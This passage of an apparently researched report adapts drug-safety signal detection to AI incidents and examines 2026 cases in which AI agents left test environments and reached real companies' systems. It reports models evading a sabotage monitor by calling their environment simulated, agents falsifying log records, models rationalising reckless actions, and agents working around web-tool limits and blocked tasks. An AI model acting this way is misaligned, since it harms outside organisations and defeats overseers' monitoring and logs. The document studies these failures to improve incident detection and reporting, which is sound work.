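Evans and colleagues' method produced 481 signals from UK reports for 1996–98. Of these, 70% were known reactions, 13% probably came from the patients' underlying disease, and 17% needed further evaluation. The known reactions show that the method can detect real effects, but not that it detects them early.

The European Medicines Agency's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) used past reports in the EU database to check when a simple rule would have flagged each of 405 medically important reactions. Regulators had added these reactions to the official information for 191 products between September 2003 and March 2007. The rule required at least three reports and a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) whose lower bound was above 1.

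The statistics flagged 217 of the reactions (54%) an average of 2.45 years before the usual methods did. They flagged another 79 later than the usual methods and missed 109 during the study period. They also produced 1,561 signals that needed evaluation, or 7.2 for every reaction caught early. The researchers concluded that regulators should use the statistics alongside their existing methods, not in place of them.

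The choice of statistic matters less than where analysts set the threshold. Candore, Juhlin and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of Statistical Signal Detection Methods Within and Across Spontaneous Reporting Databases*, tested 15 detection rules based on five statistics in seven databases. With the right thresholds, all five statistics could perform about equally well. Analysts working with a collection of AI incidents would therefore gain more from trying several thresholds on its past incidents than from debating whether to use PRR or IC.

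Haguinet and colleagues used US reports from 2015 to 2019 on 69 newly approved drugs. They counted a signal as correct if the reaction later appeared on the drug's label.

| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IC | 50.1% | 16.1% |
| IC that borrows from fixed MedDRA groups | 55.7% | 13.9% |
| IC that borrows from similar terms | 57.0% | 14.5% |
| The same, with a stricter threshold | 51.4% | 16.4% |

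Borrowing from similar terms found more reactions, and with the stricter threshold it did so without losing precision. Haguinet and colleagues also report that it found reactions more than five months earlier on average, but much of that lead comes from reactions that the standard IC never found, which the researchers counted as found in early 2020. When both methods found a reaction, they found it in the same quarter 70% of the time.

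About five in six signals were false by this measure, although some may be real reactions not yet listed on any label. The standard IC did worst on rare combinations. Among those with three or fewer reports, it found 11% of the real reactions, while borrowing found 26%, and about nine in ten signals were false with either method. A newly released AI model will usually have few reports too, so borrowing could help there if the similarity scores compared causes rather than wording.

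### A larger group or a growing one

A signal shows that a group of incidents is larger than expected, but the group may not be growing. Most statistics used in drug safety assume that a drug's effects stay the same over time. The European Medicines Agency's guideline lists exceptions, such as a manufacturing fault or a new form of misuse, where analysts should also look for changes in how often reports arrive. AI models resemble these exceptions because developers update them and people keep finding new uses for them.

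The simplest test is to compare the latest month's count with earlier months, but a rising count can be misleading. Suppose an AI system had 100 incident reports in its first six months, four of them with the same cause, and 300 in the next six, eight of them with that cause. Reports of that failure doubled, but their share of all reports about the system fell from 4% to 2.7%. The count probably rose because more people were using the system or writing about it.

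Tracking the IC over time corrects for this, but it reacts slowly once many reports have accumulated. If a model and cause have 100 reports when 100 were expected, and the next month brings 10 reports instead of the usual two, the IC only rises from 0 to 0.1, which is far from a signal. Calculating the IC for recent months alone would show the change sooner but leave fewer reports to work with.

The guideline warns that researchers have done little to test how well any of these methods detect growth. It also lists reasons for a rise that are unrelated to safety, including a product launch, publicity about an unfounded concern, and duplicates.

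### Distortions, and which are worse for AI

General publicity about a model has little effect on the IC. If coverage doubles all of M's reports, the IC only falls from 2.3 to 2.2. Publicity about a particular failure of M distorts the IC much more, because it adds to the 12 reports of that failure but not to M's 388 other reports. After a widely publicized deletion, journalists and users are more likely to report later deletions by the same agent.

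Drug databases have some protection from publicity bias, since many of their reports come from health workers. Panajotovikj and Mestres found that, excluding reports on COVID-19 vaccines, physicians and pharmacists supplied 54% of the VigiBase reports whose reporter type was known. Most AI incident collections rely mainly on news coverage, which is itself a source of publicity bias.

Underreporting is severe in both fields, but it distorts the comparison only when it is uneven. If people report one in a hundred failures for every model and cause, the shares stay the same. AI reports are especially uneven about causes, because some developers investigate and publish what went wrong and others don't. Suppose cause C lies behind 3% of the reports for every model. M's developer publishes enough for coders to identify it every time, but they can identify it in only 13% of the other models' cases.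 Coders would then find 12 cases for M and about 38 for the rest, as in the example, and the whole signal would come from M's developer being more open. Analysts can reduce this error by comparing only reports whose cause is known, although those reports may not be typical.

Reports about one dominant product can also mask a fault in another. Suppose a rival agent has a notorious failure that adds 300 reports with cause C. The expected number for M rises from 2 to 13.6, so M's 12 reports no longer stand out. A similar problem arose in drug databases during the pandemic, when COVID-19 vaccines made up 58% of all reports in the main US vaccine database. Panajotovikj and Mestres left these reports out of their signal calculations. AI collections would often need a similar step, because a few companies account for most of their incidents.

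The choice of comparison group can reverse the result. Only an agent can continue past a block, but most AI incident reports are about other things, such as deepfakes and chatbots. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 reports concern agents, including all 400 about M and all 50 with cause C. Among agents, we would expect M to have 20 reports with cause C, but it has 12, so a model that looked unusually bad now looks better than its competitors. The guideline recommends calculating within subgroups, which has improved both recall and precision in large drug databases, but it warns that small databases may not benefit. For AI agents the subgroup is probably necessary, because without it every popular agent would produce a signal for every failure that only agents can have.

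The short life of AI models may be the hardest of these problems to correct. A warning that comes 2.45 years early is valuable for a drug that stays on sale for decades, but developers often replace a model within months, so M might be gone before its third report arrives. A late signal is still useful if the next model inherits the fault through its training or tools, which is another reason to test model families and shared components as well as single versions. Signals may be most worth checking in the first months after release, because Candore and colleagues found that they become less precise as a product ages.

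### The missing denominators

Kumar and colleagues, who built the AI incident collection AIR, state that its counts can't be used to estimate how common a failure is, how risky a vendor's products are or how well a safeguard works. AIR depends on what people choose to publish, and safeguards that worked rarely make the news. It also has no record of how many agents were running.

In Kumar and colleagues' catalogue, the share of records involving actual harm depends on which sources are included. The share is 24% for the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted. It rises to 31% without the 75 records that came mainly from a single security research site, and to 40% without the ten largest sources. Differences in how incidents were disclosed may also explain why harm appears more common with greater autonomy. Actual harm occurred in 54% of the records about fully autonomous systems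 and 8% of those about simple assistants, but many of the assistant records are vulnerabilities that researchers disclosed before anyone was hurt. When Kumar and colleagues reweighted the full catalogue to give each level of autonomy the same mix of disclosure routes, the shares were all between 34% and 45% and did not rise steadily with autonomy. Some of the categories were too small for a firm conclusion.

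Aviation has taken a similar position for decades. Kumar and colleagues note that NASA, whose voluntary reporting system combines multiple reports of one event, says the system's reports can't show how often something happens or whether it is becoming more common.

Drug-safety specialists accept most of this. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* points out that even dividing reports by sales gives only a rough proxy for how often a reaction occurs, because people underreport reactions and sales only approximate the number of patients. They reply that a signal has a more modest purpose, which under the European Medicines Agency's guideline is to help decide whether someone should read the individual reports more closely. A false signal then takes some reading time, while a missed one may leave people exposed to a fault for longer.

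This is a good answer to the claim that collections without denominators are useless for detection, but it doesn't justify ranking companies by PRR. Suppose M's developer halves the failures from every cause except C. M now has 194 other reports instead of 388, and its PRR for cause C rises from 7.6 to 14.7 even though the model has become safer.

AIR's objection also applies to the signal in one respect, because the lower bound assumes that reports are independent. Kumar and colleagues avoid tests that assume independence because many of their records share a campaign, a source or a research team. Counting each campaign once would help, but the lower bound would still be more useful for deciding what to read first than for measuring certainty.

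Drug regulators also have research, cited in the guideline, showing that higher disproportionality tends to go with higher risk in epidemiological studies. Nobody has made that comparison for AI incidents, so there is less reason to assume that a higher IC means greater danger.

Outside information can sometimes supply the missing denominator. Because there were so many reports about COVID-19 vaccines, companies and regulators compared reported cases of certain conditions with the number expected from background rates, according to *Challenges and Innovations in Pharmacovigilance and Signal Management During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. This comparison requires knowing how many people were vaccinated. For AI, developers' logs could provide the equivalent figure.

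When logs are unavailable, Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating use and harm separately from public sources, such as surveys, and comparing their growth. If harm grows faster than use, the failure is becoming more frequent per use. A constant bias doesn't distort this comparison, because a source that records one case in a hundred every year still shows the right growth. Their method gives no answer when the plausible range for an estimate spans more than a factor of 100. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) also treats incident counts as a noisy signal, using them to infer which phase a type of incident has reached rather than to measure harm directly.

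A collection as small as AIR could still use the drug statistics to choose what to investigate. If 20 of its 487 records involved a particular model and 10 involved a particular cause, the expected overlap would be 0.4 records, and four records with both would be enough for a signal. Four records would be a poor basis for withdrawing the model, but one person could read them all in a morning, check that they describe separate incidents, and ask the developer for the logs.

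## Searching a developer's logs for more cases of a known failure

A developer can search its own logs for more cases of a failure without waiting for anyone to report them. Anthropic did this in the summer of 2026, after another company's disclosure, and found incidents that had gone unnoticed for up to seven months.

### From one disclosure to four incidents

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic then checked whether Claude models had also reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off. Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents, which it published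 on 30 July. It had managed to contact two of the affected organisations by then, and neither had noticed anything.

OpenAI's models had broken out of their environment, while Anthropic's had used a connection that someone had left open by mistake, so sealing one company's tests better would not have fixed the other's. The link between the incidents was still useful because it only had to give Anthropic a reason to search its logs.

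In August, Anthropic was gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, when it came across a set of test records that the July search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, which happened in January, before the other three, and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which flagged 9.2 million records, or about 2%. Claude models then reviewed the flagged records. The search found the same four incidents, which involved seven test runs, and no others of similar or greater severity.

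### What the searches could miss

Both searches looked for internet access, which is a surface trait. This was sensible because software can detect it easily and a model can hardly harm outsiders without it. But a model can behave just as recklessly in a sealed environment, where it does no harm. A search for internet access won't find these near misses, although they could have the same cause as the four incidents.

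Internet access is also a poor clue when the testers have allowed it, as the UK AI Security Institute did in the Mythos 5 test it reported on 4 August. A search for unexpected access would miss such a case, and a search for any access would flag it along with every harmless run in which a model looked something up.

The July search also had the same weakness as the blocking step in duplicate detection: reviewers can find incidents only in the records they receive, however well they judge those records. Anthropic used an AI agent to search for the relevant records, and it missed a set that included the January incident.

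The wider search could fail at its second stage, because Claude models were reviewing the conduct of other Claude models. Anthropic used the first three incidents to test a monitor built mainly to catch sabotage. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5 kept writing that its environment was simulated, which led the monitor to classify the actions as harmless. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

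Removing the reasoning could cause reviewers to miss some incidents. In the incident with Anthropic's internal research model, the monitor would probably have noticed nothing if the model had not written about the harm it had caused. A safer approach would be to review each record twice, with and without the reasoning, and have a person read those where the two verdicts differ. The reviewers in the 481-million search found the Mythos 5 incident again, but they might have missed a similar record that nobody already knew about.

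### Estimating recall

Anthropic gives no recall figure for either search. The easiest check is to see whether a search finds the cases that are already known, and the wider search found all four. If its true recall is r, and the cases are independent, the chance of finding all four is

r × r × r × r = r⁴

If the search finds each incident with probability r = 0.47, it has about a 5% chance of finding all four. Finding all four is therefore consistent with a search that misses half of all incidents. The four cases were also an easy test, because they all came from one supplier's exercises and the people who designed the search knew about them.

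Another approach is to read a random sample of the 472 million records that the first scan passed over. If people read 100,000 of them and found no incidents, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000, or 14,000 incidents in total. Random sampling is too weak for events this rare. It would work better on a smaller group of records where incidents are more likely, such as runs in which the model's target stopped responding.

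Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. The same calculation works for two searches. If they find n₁ and n₂ incidents, with m in common, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose a search for internet access finds 12 incidents, a search for models that ignored instructions finds 10, and 6 are in both. The estimated total is 20. Together the searches have found 16, so about four remain. The method assumes that an incident found by one search is no more likely to be found by the other. Anthropic's two searches badly violate this assumption, because both looked for internet access and would tend to miss the same incidents.

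The most practical test may be to plant cases. Anthropic already has records of Mythos 5 taking severely harmful actions in simulations. It could mix some of these with real records, without telling the reviewers, and count how many of the planted ones they flag. The result would apply only to incidents that resemble the planted ones, but it would show whether the reviewers can be persuaded to change a correct verdict.

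All these estimates assume that the logs are complete and accurate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covers OpenAI's July incident, gives reasons to doubt this. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 records of individual agents, plus the messages and files the agents had exchanged. A small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from this data, and the agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records. The investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

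Anthropic says Claude never tried to hide evidence in its four incidents, so falsified logs are probably less of a problem there. In September, Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate the incidents as well, initially for eight weeks. METR can see records from outside the period of the incidents, which would let it look for earlier cases. METR's investigation at OpenAI was narrower and left out some earlier incidents from training.

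### How the stated cause changed

In its 30 July report, Anthropic treated the incidents as closer to operational failures and attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, which had built the tests. On 31 August, Anthropic added two failings in the models themselves, recklessness and "motivated reasoning". The September assessment supported this diagnosis with experiments and renamed motivated reasoning "biased reasoning".

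Databases may not reflect such changes. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AIM entry dated 1 September, attributes the unauthorised access to misconfigured test environments. Someone looking for other cases of reckless agents would have had little reason to open it. A researcher who had read both of Anthropic's later posts could still miss a link by searching for only one of the two names for biased reasoning.

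The stated cause can also determine whether the public learns of an incident. In May, Google's Gemini model got into the websites of three real companies during a test run by Irregular. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), Google considered this a case of mistaken identity, not misalignment, and did not disclose it until the Wall Street Journal approached the company. *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) attributes the incident to a misconfiguration by the testing partner, as in Anthropic's case.

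Claude Opus 4.7 had also mistaken a real company for part of an exercise, and Anthropic counts that incident as misalignment. The different labels may be justified, because Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that the company was real, whereas Google says Gemini stopped each time. But outsiders can't check this without the records, and if developers only have to disclose misalignment, whether anyone else can check the cause depends on the developer's first guess about it.

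### Re-running a model from a chosen point

Anthropic changed its diagnosis partly because of resampling, its term for rerunning an incident with edited evidence. Researchers cut off the incident's record just before an important decision and change one thing, such as a clue that a system is real. They have the model continue from that point many times, with and without the change. If a continuation lasts several steps, another Claude model simulates the outside systems' responses. A language model judges whether each rerun includes the harmful action.

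The table shows how often each model went ahead. The Opus 4.7 figure includes reruns in which the model only read information on the company's site.

| Model | Change to the record | Went ahead without the change | Went ahead with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Clearer evidence that the internet was real | About 45% | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Explicit statement that the system was real | About 45% | 0% |
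| Internal research model | Real company's name replaced with an invented one | 94.5% | 100% |
| Internal research model | Reasoning altered to state that the target was real | 94.5% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | Record showing that the company had existed for years | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Notice that access was not permitted | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | Operator's note prohibiting access | 69% | 0% |

With clearer evidence, Mythos 5 said its target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it went ahead as often as before. An explicit statement stopped it, although in 22% of those reruns it started looking for a simulated way to do the same thing. A label such as "mistook a real system for a simulated one" would therefore be misleading for Mythos 5, because correcting the mistake usually didn't change its behaviour.

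In the original incident, the internal research model stopped by itself after recognising a real company, but when researchers restarted it at the same point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The reruns weaken Anthropic's cautious suggestion in July that its more advanced models might be responding better. An analyst who had only the original record, which showed an unusually good outcome, could easily have concluded that the model stops when it recognises a real target.

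Different models stopped in response to different evidence, which suggests that the incidents do not have a single cause in the models' reasoning. But in all three incidents that Anthropic studied closely, it helped to insert a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more steps since the reminder. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents and suspects that the models build up momentum. By the fix test, the reminder's effect is better evidence of a shared cause than any similarity between the written accounts, because the same change made harm less likely in all three incidents.

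An AI developer that has kept both the model and the full record of an incident can come close to returning the same model to the same moment a hundred times, with no memory of the previous attempts. Medicine and transport have nothing quite like this. Doctors sometimes give a patient a drug again to see whether a reaction returns, but the patient's body has changed since the first dose and the test may be dangerous. Crash investigators can put pilots in a simulator, but they are different pilots, and they know that something is about to go wrong. Outsiders usually have neither the model nor the record, and if a developer deletes an old model, nobody can run the experiment.

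Reruns have weaknesses too. The edited evidence may look odd to the model, and the invented responses may not match what the real systems would have returned. Reruns also start partway through an incident, so the model may keep misbehaving partly because the record already contains misbehaviour. Anthropic trusts reading a model's reasoning and asking it follow-up questions more, because researchers have more experience with those methods. But reruns are probably more useful for linking incidents by cause, because they test what would have changed the model's behaviour and don't depend on the model's account of itself, which misled Anthropic in July.

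### Looking for the origin in training

Anthropic examined its training and found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, but milder forms of it appeared in roughly 2–4% of training episodes for five recent models. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest actions by noting, correctly, that its surroundings were simulated. Most of these episodes involved computer tasks in which a flaw made the intended solution unavailable.

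There is more evidence about what reduces the behaviour. Some of Anthropic's training tasks are deliberately impossible and reward the model only for accepting failure. When Anthropic trained Mythos 5, it had early versions of a few tasks designed to teach such limits. It trained one version of the model with these tasks and one without them. Employees found the version without them much more usable, and Anthropic released that one. It now considers removing the tasks a mistake.

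In a later experiment, Anthropic resumed Mythos 5's training from a midway point with a wider range of these tasks. It scored biased reasoning in simulated scenarios from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The average was about 5.2 at the midway point, 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5, and 2.8 for the version with the extra tasks.

Anthropic has done the kind of training needed to test whether the Replit deletion and the visa applications in report D have a shared cause, but it measured biased reasoning in scenarios such as attacks on systems outside a permitted network. It did not test whether the model would respect a code freeze or leave a government form alone.

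### Blocked tasks as a possible shared cause

The 2026 incidents fall into different groups depending on whether an analyst looks at internet access or at what the model was struggling with.

| Incident | Internet access | What stood in the way of the task |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, January | Left open by mistake | The target became unreachable |
| Opus 4.7 | Left open by mistake | The model could not find the answer on the intended target |
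| Internal research model | Left open by mistake | The target shut down after 24 hours |
| Mythos 5, Anthropic's test | Left open by mistake | Unclear |
| Mythos 5, UK test | Allowed | Unclear |
| Gemini, May | Left open by mistake | Unclear |
| OpenAI's models, July | Meant to be blocked | Many agents had tasks that were impossible by mistake |
| Claude and the visa forms (report D) | Available | The practice form failed to load |

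Grouping the incidents by an open connection puts Gemini's with Anthropic's four but excludes OpenAI's, while grouping them by a blocked task includes OpenAI's and the visa forms case. METR found that the OpenAI agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks.

The fix for a blocked task is to check that each task can be done and to give the model a way to quit. Anthropic has tested giving the model a way to quit on one incident. It restarted the internal research model after the target had shut down and added a command for ending the task without penalty. The model used the command within four steps in every rerun. In the January incident, the Opus 4.6 model tried on its own to abort the task eight times, but a fault in the software running the test prevented it. A working exit would very probably have helped in both cases, so they share a cause by the fix test.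 The other incidents in this group still need the same experiment.

A factor shared by several incidents is also weak evidence of a common cause if it appears in most harmless runs. Tests often contain broken or impossible tasks, and most models given one presumably fail without harming anyone. To judge the link, Anthropic would have to compare how often models cause harm when their task is blocked and when it isn't, which its logs should make possible.

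The October disclosure gives more reason to make that comparison. Anthropic sorted its cases into four categories by what Claude did: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting around the limits of its own web tool. The last two involve persistence by definition, since Claude met a restriction and worked around it. So did the visa applications, which fall under sensitive forms. Anthropic gives few details about each case, partly at the request of the organisations involved, so it is hard to tell how many began with Claude being blocked.

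Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the four cybersecurity incidents and says they had minimal real-world impact. This explains how it could report in September that a search of 481 million records had found nothing else of similar severity, then publish four more categories of unwanted behaviour a month later. Reporting only the worst cases leaves out minor ones that might show a pattern. Southern (2026) notes in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for internal evaluations. That should prevent most repeats in tests, but some of the cases happened while employees were using Claude for their own work.

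OpenAI could make the same comparison across its own incidents. On 16 September it published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months, as part of *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. If each report included whether the model had been blocked, researchers could test the link across two developers.

### What an earlier link could have shown

Anthropic says it had already described milder forms of both biased reasoning and recklessness in its system cards, the documents it publishes about each new model. In one business simulation, for example, Claude Fable 5 talked itself into price-fixing after having called the practice unethical. The risk reports that Anthropic published in early 2026 contain similar notes:

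| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early Opus 4.6 gains access to a real organisation's system; nobody notices |
| February | A risk report on Opus 4.6 describes unauthorised emails and risky actions without permission |
| April | A risk report on Mythos Preview notes that it can take concerning actions to get around obstacles, as Opus 4.6 can |
| From April | The other three incidents occur |
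| July | OpenAI's disclosure prompts Anthropic to search its logs |

The February notes come from NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, and the April comparison comes from Anthropic's own report. Anthropic's logs already contained the record of the January incident when the February report came out.

Suppose someone had searched the logs in February for runs like those described in the notes on Opus 4.6, in which the model met an obstacle and kept going. Software could easily have found the run with eight failed attempts to abort a task, and a person who read that record would have learned that the test was connected to the internet. Closing the connection then would probably have prevented the other three incidents.

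The January record would also have made the notes look more serious. An unauthorised email is a minor problem, but the same tendency had now led a model into an outsider's system. Anthropic might have given this some weight when it chose between the two versions of Mythos 5. Its tests showed the released version to be slightly worse aligned, but within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic might also have added a test with no permitted solution, which it had never tried in a cybersecurity exercise before the incidents.

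The link would have helped less in predicting how Mythos 5 would reason. The January model never described its surroundings as simulated. In 87% of its recorded thoughts, it treated the systems it was attacking as part of the exercise, and it never raised the question of whether it had permission. In this respect it resembled Opus 4.7 much more than Mythos 5. An analyst could have predicted more recklessness from the January incident, but not that Mythos 5 would explain away nearly every sign that the internet was real.

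The right note is also easier to pick out in hindsight. The risk reports covered many other concerns, and some of the figures were improving. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of outside notes on the Mythos Preview system card, the failure rate on a test of destructive actions fell from 25% for Opus 4.5 to 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. Someone reading those numbers in April could reasonably have concluded that the problem was going away.

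The larger obstacle was that nobody knew of an incident to link the notes to. Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of the records afterwards. If it had sampled one run in twenty, for example, it would have had a 5% chance of picking the January run. Searching all the records for a few easily detected signs, such as failed attempts to quit or targets that had stopped responding, would have given it a much better chance of finding that run.

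## What must be recorded and shared to find links in time

In August, Anthropic could find its January incident because it still had the log. Outsiders usually have only what a developer chooses to publish. Each method for linking incidents fails when certain facts are missing, so those facts form a short list of what to record about every incident and near miss.

### The smallest useful record

| Field | What to enter | What goes wrong without it |
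|---|---|---|
| Dates and source | When the event began, when someone noticed it, and who reported it | Duplicates such as A and B count as two incidents |
| Exact model version | The developer's build number as well as the product name | A faulty version gets mixed up with a repaired one, and products built on one model look unrelated |
| Tools and permissions | What the system was meant to be able to do, what it could actually do, and who supplied each part | Nobody can link A, C and E through a missing approval step, or Anthropic's four break-ins through an open connection |
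| Instructions | The exact wording that set the task and its limits | Ignoring a prohibition looks the same as never having received one |
| Trigger | What happened just before, and whether an adversary was involved | Attacks such as E end up in a group with A |
| Response to a block | Whether the system met an obstacle, and whether it then stopped, asked or found another way | A and D appear to have nothing in common |
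| Suspected causes | Every plausible factor, with a date and a level of confidence | An early guess passes for a finding after the developer has dropped it |
| Logs | What the developer kept, where, and until when | Nobody can test a suspected link by rerunning the model |
| Links | Related incidents, the kind of link and the evidence, including links that someone checked and rejected | The next analyst has to start again |

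Permissions need two entries, one for the intended set-up and one for the actual set-up, because the two can differ, as they did in Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises. The field for blocks needs a "no block" option. If people fill it in only when there was an obstacle, nobody can tell whether blocked runs go wrong more often than others.

Public collections can't fill in most of this themselves, because only the companies that build and run the systems have the information.

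Sidhu and colleagues propose a reporting template that comes fairly close to this record. Reporters give the model version, the connected tools, the degree of autonomy and the suspected contributing factors, and they can mark dates and damage as known, estimated or unknown. The body that receives the first report gives it an identifier, which later reports on the same incident cite. This would suit a case like Anthropic's, where the stated cause changed between July and September. But the identifier links only reports about the same incident. The template has no separate fields for links to other incidents, for preserved logs or for what the system did when it was blocked.

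A shared vocabulary matters as much as the list of fields. In November 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) changed its form for reporting cyberattacks so that its analysts could see when attacks on different organisations belonged to one campaign. *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the form now uses terms from a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. Without an equivalent catalogue for AI incidents, two developers could describe the same workaround so differently that a search would not match their reports.

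### How aviation gets people to report

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport and hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the air traffic controller's clearance allowed. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

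The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a system for reporting near misses the following year. Pilots were reluctant to use it because the FAA could also punish them. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish anyone, took over collecting the reports. It still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) with FAA money.

Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report voluntarily and get limited immunity in return. If someone breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA will generally not fine them or suspend their licence. The immunity doesn't cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence, and it doesn't apply to anyone with another violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation if it learns of it some other way.

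NASA's analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, first look for urgent hazards. They merge reports of the same event, code the most significant reports in full, and sometimes phone the reporter for details. If a hazard needs action, they alert whoever can fix it, such as an airport or a manufacturer, but they can't order a fix. Then they remove names, airlines and exact dates, and return the identifying part of the form to the reporter.

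This protects reporters well, but it limits later linking. Analysts can merge two accounts of one event while they still have the details. If someone suspects years later that several reports concerned the same aircraft or the same overworked crew, nobody can check this or phone the reporters again.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has collected more than two million. NASA warns against using these numbers to estimate how often problems occur, because a hundred voluntary reports of a problem show only that it happened at least about a hundred times.

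The system would be hard to copy for AI for two reasons. First, the pilot who reports is usually the person who made the mistake, so personal immunity is a strong incentive to report. An engineer who notices a misbehaving model has often done nothing wrong, and has more to fear from an employer than from a regulator. Second, there are thousands of airline crews but only a handful of leading AI developers. Hiding which developer filed a report might mean removing the model version, the tools and the date, which are among the facts needed to link incidents.

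### What current rules ask for

A reporting rule helps link incidents only if it covers near misses, collects information about causes, and gets the record to someone who can compare it with others. The table shows the main rules as of the start of December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Near misses | Causes | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | In force | No | Not specified | EU AI Office |
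| EU Code of Practice, which details those duties | Voluntary | Only as patterns connected to a serious incident | Root-cause analysis | EU AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Only some deception by a model | Not required | State Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | As in California | Not required | A new state office, DIGIT |
| OECD reporting framework | Voluntary | No | Detailed categories | Whoever adopts it |
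| US federal key practices | Voluntary, October 2026 | Yes | Root-cause analysis | NIST, the NSA and CISA |

Three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" in SB 53 require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents falsified some of their records during the July break-in at Hugging Face, which seems close to the fourth kind. But California officials said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

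*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) finds that no breakout so far has clearly met California's definition of a reportable incident. New York and Illinois will use essentially the same definition under laws that take effect at the start of 2027. Both states require reports within 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days, but the shorter deadline doesn't affect incidents that fall outside the definition. A report in California must include the date, the reason the event qualifies and a short description. The state will publish only anonymised totals, which can't be used to link incidents.

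OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the EU's AI Office. Fischer and Presta write that the office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation, although it remains unclear whether the AI Act required a report. The Act's list of serious harms doesn't obviously include this kind of break-in, and the Commission's guidance that cybersecurity breaches count is not binding.

The OECD framework covers causes in the most detail. Sidhu and colleagues explain that it distinguishes direct causes from contributing factors, offers categories such as overreliance and human error, and lets reporters describe failures in the data, the model or the wider system. It would produce good records for linking, but it doesn't require anyone to file them.

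The US federal practices, which are voluntary, best match what is needed to link incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) covers events during training, testing and use, whether or not they harm outsiders. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI.) It defines a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. According to Hoefer, it also asks developers for tamper-resistant logs, root-cause analysis and reports on what they learned.

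Federal policy is still changing. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reports that the visa applications in D prompted the first action of the White House's new Super Intelligence Force. The force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and assigned an official to design a way to do so. It has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). By early December the approach had softened. A presidential memo gave federal agencies 12 months to encourage voluntary reports of cyber threats by easing companies' liability, according to Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists sharing incident information and deciding who is responsible for what as future work.

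### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI's brief makes seven recommendations, most of which would help people find links. The mandatory reporting it recommends would include near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. It would therefore cover D and the break-ins during cybersecurity exercises, which all happened before or outside normal use by customers.

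Governments would also specify what data developers must preserve and require more reliable attribution, so that people can tell whose agent did something. Without it, an organisation whose website behaves strangely may never learn that an AI agent was responsible. The organisation would then report an unknown intruder, and nobody could connect that report with the developer's log.

Independent investigators would examine sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Developers would have to plan fixes, regulators would follow up, and the lessons would go to the whole industry. GovAI notes that the EU doesn't currently require outside investigations or routine sharing of lessons. The remaining recommendation is to pilot safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly.

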